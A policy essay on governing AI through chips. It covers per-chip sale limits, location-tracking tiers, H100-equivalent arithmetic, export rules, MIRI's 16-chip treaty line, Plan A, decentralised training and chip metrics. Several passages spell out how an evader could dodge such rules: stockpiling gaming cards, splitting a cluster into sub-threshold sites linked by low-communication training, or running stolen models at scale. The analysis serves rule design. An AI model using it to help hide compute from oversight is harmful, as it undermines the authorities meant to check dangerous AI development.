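# Sale limits and location tracking for consumer AI chips

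## Consumer chips, AI chips and hidden clusters: the background

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it needs. Its best-known instrument is the export control, which governments use to keep advanced AI chips out of certain countries. Two other instruments would apply to chips both at home and abroad. A single-unit limit is the highest specification at which a shop may sell one chip without registration or a licence. Location tracking requires owners of stronger chips to report where the chips are, with heavier duties for each higher class of chip, or tracking tier. Together, the two are meant to make it hard to build a covert cluster from many small purchases. A covert cluster is a group of chips that work together on AI without the knowledge of the authority that should know about them.

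Regulators are drawn to hardware because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has an algorithm or a trained model can copy it, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship, house and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power governable. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because the number of arithmetic operations roughly measures what an AI developer can achieve.

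Very few firms make AI chips, so a regulator who wants to know how many powerful ones exist can also start with a handful of order books. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the leading-edge ones. Three companies make most of the specialised memory that goes into them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines in the factories. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of the total in 2025. This advantage may not last. Ansari argues that the dominance of so few manufacturers is coming to an end, while the more ambitious on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then about 4 more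 years to spread.

### Two kinds of chip and one unit

A consumer chip is a processor that the public can buy in a graphics card, desktop, laptop, console or phone. A data-centre chip is a processor for racks of linked servers, sold mainly to cloud and AI companies. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Nvidia developed its AI processors from its graphics chips, which is why people still call them GPUs, or graphics processing units. Both do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once.

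Data-centre chips differ from consumer graphics cards mainly in how fast they move data. They have high memory bandwidth, so data moves quickly between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and fast interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same task. A graphics card may calculate quickly but still spend much of its time waiting for data from other chips. Its effective performance, the work it does on a real AI task, then falls well short of its peak rate.

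Comparing such different products requires a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines it by peak speed on dense 8-bit operations. ("8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping zeros.) The conversion is one division and one multiplication:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

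Google's TPUv7, for instance, performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e.

US export law uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the bit length of the operation. The two units usually rank chips alike, because halving the bit length roughly doubles the rate, so the product stays about the same. But both are specification-sheet figures, and neither accounts for memory or interconnect. This omission matters most for consumer chips, because those are their weakest points.

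### Why neither simple rule works

If a government tracks only data-centre chips, someone who wants a hidden cluster can build it from graphics cards. The cluster will be slower, hotter and harder to program than one built from H100s, but none of it will be on the register. Tracking every chip would close this gap, but it would also put games consoles and family laptops on the register, though their owners have given an AI regulator no reason to monitor them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024), an early and influential case for governing AI through hardware, warns that poorly scoped controls of this kind can damage privacy and centralise power.

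Combining a single-unit limit with tracking tiers is meant to avoid both failures. Below the limit, people buy chips as they do now, but a sale above it leaves a record, and the strongest chips carry the strictest location requirements. Each measure covers the chips that the other handles poorly. Tracking suits strong chips because a dangerous cluster needs relatively few of them and their owners are mostly companies that already keep inventories. Weak chips are hard to track because there are so many of them in so many homes, so the limit instead raises the number an evader has to collect.

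The arithmetic is simple. Let *C* be the size of cluster that matters, in H100e of real work, *L* the limit for a chip sold singly, in H100e on paper, and *e* the fraction of paper performance that survives when many such chips work together. The evader needs at least

*N* = *C* ÷ (*L* × *e*)

chips. Take a cluster of 1,000 H100e, a figure chosen only for easy division. If the limit is a tenth of an H100 and nothing goes to waste, the evader must buy 10,000 chips. If half the performance goes to waste, the number is 20,000. Lower the limit to a hundredth of an H100 and it rises to 100,000 even without waste. Somewhere along that scale the buying, the electricity or the warehouse ought to attract notice. But the formula also shows what the limit cannot do. It makes hidden clusters bulkier without making them impossible, and it protects nobody unless some authority is in a position to notice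 the bulk. A buyer who can order 10,000 permitted cards in one consignment has lost very little.

### Where the idea stands

No law now in force appears to combine a single-unit limit with tracking tiers. The closest existing proposals and laws are a published plan for an international agreement, export law based on thresholds, and bills that would add tracking to that law.

The plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at everything. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and say that the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal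 has to hold even if each government expects the other to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all the existing ones are, and move all of them into data centres that each side can audit. The project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, because there are customer records and AI data centres are so large. The aim is for each side to know where the other's chips are, so that neither can train a dangerous system unseen.

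Phones and laptops stay outside these controls. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later Astral Codex Ten post, explains that training one frontier model on them would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could enlist that many in secret. The planners would step in only if consumer production were on course to reach about twice its present level. They would then either redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI or adopt a cap-and-trade scheme, which would limit the total number of chips made, but not the power of each chip, through permits that makers can trade.

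This reasoning is more convincing for phones than for gaming cards. In the post's example, hundreds of small chips add up to one H100. Nvidia's strongest gaming cards each have well over a tenth of an H100's peak rate, so on paper fewer than ten would match it. Slow links between the cards would reduce their combined performance, perhaps by a lot, but combining them would still be far easier than combining phones. A covert project less ambitious than a frontier training run would also need fewer chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, says the plan left the reviewer more nervous about covert projects, because its case depends on plausible but uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project needs.

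In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, that he half regretted a story in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would more likely come first and make the deal easier to reach. If he is right, a country might well write rules for its own chip market before there is a treaty for them to fit.

US law already controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls, which have covered these chips broadly since October 2022. Successive administrations have tightened and loosened them several times. A chip is controlled if its performance exceeds set thresholds, and whether the exporter then needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will use it. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), up to November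 2026 exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other states, wherever those companies operated. Early in 2026 the government moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some chips just below the frontier. The change was conditional, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), on total shipments to China staying within 50 percent of equivalent shipments to US users.

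In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a further rule, on remote access. It extends the licence requirement to five more countries and requires a licence for controlled chips bound for any data centre worldwide that gives companies from the restricted states access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts that threshold at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can run across several linked data centres. In this one setting, US law now applies a threshold to total computing power as well as to individual chips.

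The new licence requirement still doesn't solve the consumer problem, because it applies only to controlled chips. A large cluster of processors below the control threshold falls outside it, and an American who buys a graphics card in an American shop is not subject to the export rules. Ansari had pointed out in April that the controls assume somebody can stop restricted parties from pooling lower-performance chips, but provide no means of doing so. The Commerce Department drafted a framework with licensing tiers that rose with planned computing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, its lowest tier would have covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, but the department withdrew the draft in 2026. Those tiers were based on the number of chips in a shipment, whereas tracking tiers would be based on how powerful each chip is.

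### Two reasons to track a chip

People who favour location tracking want it for different purposes. Some want to catch diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold chip to a user or place for which it was not authorised. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents location-reporting hardware as a way for owners to prove that their chips have not reached restricted buyers. The Chip Security Act is also meant to catch diversion. Congressional leaders have cleared the bill for the annual defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad.

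Others want to verify a limit on AI development itself, which depends on first knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers two ways to find out: physical inspection, which could begin at once, and attestation, a cryptographic proof made with a key inside the chip. A critic of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft scheme for checking what declared chips are computing, objected that the scheme fails if a government and its companies can build data centres unknown to the verifier, and the author conceded the point.

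Export law and a deal like Plan A treat chips differently. An H100 that arrived in Shenzhen without a licence violates export law, but the deal would allow it once it was in a declared and audited data centre. Export law does not restrict a gaming card in a bedroom in Ohio, but under the deal the card would be of slight interest to Beijing, because the US government could in principle gather ten thousand like it.

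The right limit therefore differs too. A rule against smuggling can set its limit to cover the chips that a rival badly wants and cannot easily make, and can apply it at the border. Leakage weakens such a rule but does not defeat it (Epoch AI's estimates of past smuggling into China run to hundreds of thousands of H100e, and the controls remain in place). A rule that verifies a development limit has to derive its sale limit from the size of the cluster. If the authority can count on noticing an accumulation only once it reaches *N* chips, the single-unit limit can be no higher than *C* ÷ (*N* × *e*). The rule also has to hold inside every country that signs, for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and against governments as well as smugglers. This is far harder, and Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms it needs most are also the least mature. Legislators therefore have no reason to expect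 a threshold copied from export law to suit a rule of this second kind.

The same formula gives a rule-maker an order of work. The first step is to decide what size of cluster matters, since every other number depends on it. The second is to choose a measure of a chip, which has to reflect memory and interconnect for the limit to be useful for graphics cards. The rule-maker can then propose a limit for chips sold singly, assign tracking duties to the tiers above it, and choose a method of checking that a chip is where its owner reports it to be. Chips below the limit report nothing, so the authority needs another way to spot a large accumulation of them. The last step is to set practical terms for existing cards, resale, privacy and cost. The rule-maker will probably have to revisit earlier steps. If nobody can reliably notice fewer than 50,000 purchases, for example, the rule-maker has to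 either lower the limit or accept a larger hidden cluster.

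## Deciding how large a hidden cluster matters

Whether a hidden cluster is dangerous depends on its use as well as its number of chips. A thousand H100s might forecast the weather, which harms no one, or train a model that a government has good reason to forbid. A rule-maker therefore has to start by naming the smallest AI project that would be dangerous if it stayed hidden, then estimate how much computing it takes and decide how long the authorities need to find it. A hidden cluster matters if it is large enough to finish that project in less time than that.

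### From a training run to a number of chips

For a project that trains a new model, the usual formula is

time = training operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

The training operations are all the multiplications and additions in the run. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak rate that a chip sustains in practice. Even in a good data centre, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 50 percent is slightly optimistic.

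An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster of 1,000 H100e from the previous section would perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ per second at 50 percent utilisation. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take this cluster 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

If that were the whole story, a thousand hidden chips would worry nobody. But several things shorten the 32 years. One is lower precision. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train in 8-bit needs only 16 years. (This is also a trap for anyone checking such sums. Epoch AI defines the H100e by its 8-bit rate, but many published calculations use the 16-bit rate, and the answers then differ by a factor of two.)

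Better algorithms matter more, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. A tenfold saving would cut the 32 years to a little over three. An evader can also gain by waiting. Suppose the operations needed for a given model fall by a factor of three each year. An evader who held the chips for three and a quarter years before starting would then need about eleven more months, and would finish roughly four years from now. An authority that relied on the 32-year figure would have overestimated the time needed by a factor of about eight.

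Assuming that a smaller model is dangerous produces the largest reduction. The running times below are for four sizes of run, all at 50 percent utilisation.

| Training operations | 16 H100e, 8-bit | 1,000 H100e, 16-bit | 1,000 H100e, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7 days | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 23 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | 20 years | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 990 years | 32 years | 16 years |

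A rule-maker instead puts the time into the formula and solves for the number of chips. A government that wants any hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to take at least ten years can tolerate clusters of up to about 3,200 H100e, assuming 16-bit training. If it is concerned about runs as small as 10²⁴ operations and wants them to take at least two years, it can tolerate only 32 H100e, or 16 assuming 8-bit training.

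### The sixteen-chip line

The best-known draft treaty on the subject would ban concentrations of more than about 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal for a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to make these rules enforceable.

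The reasoning behind the 16-H100 limit appears in the notes to a closely related draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. People with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do small-scale training easily, but prohibited training would be impractical. The drafters also wanted to avoid affecting hobbyists, and few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are harder to find than large ones, and the drafters admit that even 16 would be a challenge. They would still let the treaty's agency lower the limit, perhaps to 8.

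One reader of the proposal objected that a limit of 16 H100s seemed a bit too low. He calculated that 16 chips running at 16-bit precision would need 1,981 years to match the largest training runs of the day. Those runs had caused no catastrophe, so he saw no reason to forbid a cluster that could not match them within any plausible lifetime of the treaty. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, he arrived at a limit of 64 H100s, which would take about 50 years to complete a frontier-sized run. Memory would be a further obstacle, because a frontier model is too large to train on 16 chips.

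One of MIRI's authors replied that the two sides were assuming training runs of different sizes. The treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴ operations, and the objector had used a figure 500 times higher. The author also preferred the 8-bit rate, which halves each of the objector's time estimates. Both sides' arithmetic was correct, but they disagreed about which training run is the smallest dangerous one, and the formula cannot be used to settle that.

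The main argument for setting the ceiling so far below existing models is that algorithms improve. If the operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in less than six years, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. At that rate, the objector's allowance of a factor of ten would be gone in about two years. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research into better algorithms, and the website's notes call the 16-chip limit plausibly sufficient only in combination with such a ban. If the ban worked, 16 would be stricter than necessary and a limit of around 64 would do. If it failed, better algorithms would soon make both limits too high.

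The AI Futures Project considers a different harm and reaches a much larger number. Its planners allow for a government that cheats by keeping the 1.5 percent of existing chips they do not expect to locate. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, and the decisive military advantage that would come with it. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100e worldwide, and 1.5 percent of that is 225,000 H100e, about 14,000 times MIRI's line. One country's share would be smaller, though the total would have grown by 2029. By the formula, 225,000 H100e could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 51 days.

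The AI Futures Project is evidently prepared to tolerate a hidden copy of a 2025 frontier model. Its *Plan A* lets declared laboratories keep advancing, so a secret project would have to overtake them to be a threat. The deal also needs to hold only from 2029 until about 2040. MIRI's halt has no planned end date, and no declared laboratories would be advancing ahead of a secret project. However, this part of *Plan A* is among the least settled. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners write that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty" about their model of these projects.

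The rest of this section uses a cluster of 1,000 H100e as its example, a size between these two positions. It is about 60 times MIRI's limit on cluster size and well under one percent of what *Plan A* might leave unaccounted for. It could exceed MIRI's ceiling on training compute in two or three weeks. Matching the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take it about 15 months, going by the usual estimate of around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A government might reasonably choose a larger or smaller cluster, and the later estimates would scale with that choice.

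### The same cluster in gaming cards

These figures are in H100s, but an evader who wants to stay off a register would buy other chips, such as gaming cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper on how governments could check one another's compliance, treats 100 high-end gaming cards as equal to about 33 H100s. At that rate, MIRI's 16 H100e comes to about 48 cards, and the example cluster to about 3,000.

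The drafters' reassurance about hobbyists holds for H100s, and a few old consoles would not cross the limit either. But 48 good graphics cards could cross it if they count as AI chips. A large gaming café, a small animation studio or a university teaching laboratory has that many, already connected by a local network. The drafters leave the definition of an AI chip to a future technical body, though one of them has said he expects it to cover the powerful desktop processors now sold for AI work. Including gaming cards would extend a limit meant for half-million-dollar clusters to ordinary businesses, while excluding them would let people build large clusters from gaming cards without crossing it.

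The conversion of three cards to one H100 is consistent with *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The study estimates that data-centre processors were about three times as fast as consumer ones at training large models in 2025, and that the gap will widen to about five times by 2035. Even so, it finds that a stockpile of consumer cards could reproduce GPT-4.

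A threshold set in H100e becomes stricter for consumers every year unless somebody revises it, because the H100e is tied to a chip from 2022 while gaming cards keep getting faster. The widening gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips does not prevent this. A gaming card of 2035 could be five times slower than the data-centre chips of its day and still be faster than an H100, in which case fewer than 16 cards would cross MIRI's line.

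There is a second weakness in the conversion, which is that 100 cards equal 33 H100s only if they can work together about as well as H100s do. The 50 percent utilisation in the formula assumes a proper data centre. If 3,000 gaming cards on slow links deliver only half of what the conversion promises, the evader needs 6,000 of them, and if they deliver a tenth, 30,000. (How to measure a single chip's memory and links is the business of the next section.)

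### Can scattered chips work as one?

Training is hard to spread out because the chips must keep synchronizing with one another. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts a little at a time. To use many chips at once, a developer typically gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates changes to its copy. The groups then average these changes, apply the average to every copy so the copies stay identical, and move on to the next batch. A large run may repeat this hundreds of thousands of times, and each time every group has to send out a block of data about as large as the model.

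For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the block is 20 gigabytes. The fastest links in a data centre move hundreds of gigabytes per second, so the exchange takes a fraction of a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need about 27 minutes. If the calculation takes ten seconds, chips in people's homes would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time.

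Low-communication training avoids most of this delay by letting the copies differ for a while. Each group trains alone for, say, 500 steps. The groups then average the changes to their copies and continue from the new common position. They can also round the numbers before sending them. With one exchange every 500 steps and one byte per number instead of two, the 27 minutes falls to an average of 1.6 seconds per step, and the idle time falls from over 99 percent to about 14 percent. However, copies that train alone drift apart, and a run with many groups may need more operations to reach the same quality.

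These methods do not reduce the memory each group of cards needs. Each group must hold the whole model, along with the running totals that training keeps for every parameter. With the usual method, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion parameters. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes cannot hold that, so each copy needs at least five cards. These must exchange data within every step, so they need to be in the same machine or at least the same room. An evader with 3,000 cards could in principle spread such a run over 600 addresses. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, or 500 cards per copy, so the same 3,000 cards could be spread over six addresses at most. Software can move some of the data into a computer's ordinary memory, but this slows training. In general, larger models force a hidden cluster to look more like a data centre,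 which helps the authorities.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two kinds of training that often go under one name. In the first, a single organisation runs a training job across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In the second, many independent contributors pool their chips, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect. A secret government project would resemble GPT-4.5 in having a single owner, so it would not have to handle strangers dropping out and sometimes cheating, as volunteer networks do. Its network links, though, might be closer to INTELLECT-1's, because inspectors look for things like a private fibre line between two warehouses.

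INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. That comes to roughly 6 × 10²² operations. Up to 14 machines with eight H100s each took part at one time, on three continents, and the developers reported that the chips were busy for 83 to 96 percent of the time, depending on how far apart they were. This is a surprisingly small loss for a network that crossed oceans. (It is also a different measure from the utilisation in the formula, which counts how much of its peak rate a chip achieves while it is busy.)

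INTELLECT-2 followed in April 2025, with about 30 billion parameters. While the run was in progress, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who publishes a weekly AI newsletter, counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. He had predicted a run of that size by April, and now predicted one of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. He tracks these runs because much AI policy is based on the assumption that only a few organisations can gather enough computing power in one place. The parameter count somewhat overstates what the contributors achieved, because they only gave further training to an existing open model.

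According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run by mid-2026 had reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. The post presents this as reassuring, and it is if the concern is frontier models. But if a frontier model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 0.1 percent of that is 5 × 10²³, which is 50 times the level at which MIRI's agreement would begin to require approval and half the level at which it would ban training altogether. So on MIRI's view of the danger, decentralised training is already almost large enough to matter.

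It also exposes a gap in the sixteen-chip threshold, which applies to chips that are connected together or share a facility. Sixty-three separate clusters of 16 H100e, each below the threshold, add up to slightly more than 1,000 H100e. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a training copy of a model with up to about 80 billion parameters. With low-communication methods, the 63 sites could train such a model together. To prevent this, a treaty would have to define a cluster by what its chips are jointly doing, regardless of location, and that is much harder for an inspector to see than a rack of chips.

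Nobody has yet demonstrated the same thing with gaming cards at anything near this scale. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s, and as Astral Codex Ten points out, the record run also used specialised AI chips, just in different places. The evidence shows that distance reduces performance only slightly when every site has a strong machine. It is much weaker for sites where five or ten gaming cards share an ordinary motherboard, so a rule-maker who assumes that those sites keep half their performance is guessing.

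### Phones and laptops

Weaker devices should be even harder to combine. According to Astral Codex Ten, *Plan A* estimates that one frontier run would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A rough calculation suggests the order of magnitude is right. If there are 8 billion such devices, each with a peak of 10¹² operations per second, and the run lasts 100 days, then 5 percent of them, or 400 million, would complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations at about 15 percent of peak. With 10 percent of the devices, about 7 percent of peak would be enough.

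Even those rates seem to overstate what an evader could achieve. A phone has a few gigabytes of memory, and the job may need terabytes per copy, so thousands of phones would have to exchange data within every step over home and mobile connections. The evader could well need more than 10 percent of the world's devices, or the task could be impossible even with all of them. The estimate therefore seems a safe basis for a plan that exempts phones.

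The argument that nobody could secretly enlist enough consumer devices is safe for frontier runs, which would need about 400 million of them. It is much weaker for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which is 500 times smaller and would proportionally take only 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the world's devices, or about a million. Criminals have assembled larger botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, although these would make very poor training clusters because machines drop out whenever their owners switch them off. The argument will also weaken over time, but slowly. Astral Codex Ten expects that the computing power of consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s, unless AI itself sets off an economic boom.

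### Work that barely needs links

Slow connections hamper training from scratch more than any other use of a cluster, and they hamper inference (running a finished model) the least. In inference, each machine or small group of machines holds its own copy of the model and answers its own requests. The copies don't have to average anything or wait for one another, and only text travels over the network.

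Much of reinforcement learning works the same way. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, can take most of the computing, and each is independent of the rest. A rollout of 10,000 tokens is a text file of perhaps 50 kilobytes, which a home connection can upload in an instant. The machines that do the actual training have to send out something much larger, the updated model. For 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 64 gigabytes, but it can be sent in the background, and rollouts from a slightly outdated copy are still useful. INTELLECT-2 was a run of this type, which helps to explain how its contributors could handle a model three times the size of INTELLECT-1 only a few months later.

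Gaming cards are better suited to generating text with a model than to training one from scratch. Generating text doesn't require the running totals that training keeps for each parameter, and developers can round the parameters to four bits each. A 32-billion-parameter model then takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good card.

The formula at the start of this section does not cover such uses. Suppose someone has downloaded an open model or stolen a closed one, and wants to run as many copies as possible. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter in use. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 1,000 H100e at only 10 percent utilisation would produce 500,000 tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for 10,000 copies working around the clock on software, hacking or AI research. The same cluster would need 32 years to train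 a frontier model, but it could run these copies from the first day. A rule-maker who fears this more than a secret training run should set the threshold by the number of copies a cluster can run. Scattering the chips across buildings would then give the authorities little protection, because a few cards in one building need to send almost no data to the cards in another.

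## Measuring a chip by performance, memory, bandwidth and networking

A good gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's performance for training a model and about half for running one. No single number expresses both, so a rule based on a chip's capability has to measure several properties, most importantly arithmetic rate, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect. Each can limit a different kind of AI work, and chipmakers are free to improve any that the rule ignores.

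### Arithmetic, and how US law counts it

US export law begins with arithmetic. The formula for TPP is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the law uses the one that gives the highest product. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs 1,979 trillion, which gives about the same TPP.

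The calculation is easy to get wrong for a gaming card. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, its top gaming card since early 2025, at 3,352 trillion operations per second. That is a 4-bit rate that assumes sparsity. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's chips can save work when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. This doubles the advertised rate, but the law counts only dense operations, so the correct result is 1,676 × 4, or about 6,700. Multiplying the advertised figure by four would give about 13,400 and wrongly suggest that the card nearly matches an H100.

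A calculated TPP can just as easily be too low. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), an independent register of chips, lists the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make its TPP only about 3,350. That rate applies when the card keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as developers normally do in training. Doing so halves the speed of Nvidia's gaming cards but doesn't slow the H100. The RTX 5090's correct TPP is therefore 42 percent of an H100's, although its peak rate for ordinary training is only 21 percent of the H100's.

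Very low precision causes a similar problem at the top of the market. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip performs 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 3,400 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its TPP is 53,600 at 4-bit precision and 27,200 at 8-bit precision, and the higher figure would apply under the law. But the same article expresses doubt that the chip's 4-bit format is precise enough for training, so the higher TPP may reflect speed that a developer could use only to run finished models.

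The law also uses a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, compared with about 750 square millimetres and about 9 for the RTX 5090's chip. BIS introduced this measure in 2023 because buyers could otherwise get around the TPP limit by combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. A single-unit limit based on density alone would catch harmless products, because density measures how efficiently a maker has used the silicon, and a small modern chip can be very dense without being powerful. The law therefore combines a density limit with a minimum TPP.

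A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train a model or read a long prompt, where the model processes many words at once. A rule without a limit on arithmetic speed would therefore miss the chips that are best for training. But the speed on a specification sheet is a peak, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, and how close a chip gets to it depends mostly on its memory.

### Bandwidth and the roofline

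Engineers estimate the effect of memory with a relation called the roofline:

attainable rate = the lesser of the peak rate and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a chip does with each byte it fetches from memory. When this number is high, the chip's arithmetic units stay busy and its peak calculation rate limits its speed, but when it is low, the units spend time waiting for data.

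Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes per number, takes about 137 billion operations. The chip has to read two tables and write a third, about 100 megabytes in all, so it does roughly 1,365 operations per byte. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to support about 4,600 trillion operations per second, but its peak is 989 trillion. The RTX 5090 moves 1.79 terabytes per second, enough for about 2,400 trillion operations per second, but its peak is 209.5 trillion. Arithmetic speed is therefore the limit for both chips, and the H100 is 4.7 times as fast at this multiplication.

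Generating text is different because the chip has to read every parameter in use to produce each token. The 32-billion-parameter model from the previous section fills 16 gigabytes when rounded to four bits per parameter. For each parameter, the chip reads half a byte and does two operations, or four operations per byte. At that ratio, the roofline limits the H100 to 13.4 trillion operations per second, 1.4 percent of its peak, and the RTX 5090 to about 7.2 trillion. The H100 can therefore generate at most about 209 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 about 112, which shrinks the H100's lead from 4.7 times to 1.9.

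*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing, similarly puts text generation for a few users at one or two operations per byte, on chips built for 200 to 300. A data centre can close much of this gap by answering many requests together, since it then reads the parameters once for the whole batch. In the example, an H100 would need about 74 simultaneous requests before arithmetic became the limit again. A hidden cluster running thousands of copies of a model could do the same if it had enough memory for all the requests.

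A rule that leaves out bandwidth would treat the H100 and its successor, the H200, as equivalent. Both have the same TPP, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200 and 3.35 for the H100, so the H200 can generate text up to 43 percent faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under earlier US limits on exports to China, has a TPP of about 2,370, only 15 percent of the H100's, but a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. By the roofline model, it should generate text for a single user faster than an H100.

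Much of the difference between data-centre and consumer chips comes from the type of memory. Most high-end data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor. Gaming cards use graphics memory (GDDR), which is cheaper and slower. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic performance grows more than a hundredfold in ten years and bandwidth only about eightfold. A measure based on arithmetic alone therefore overstates progress in any work that depends on memory, by a margin that grows each year.

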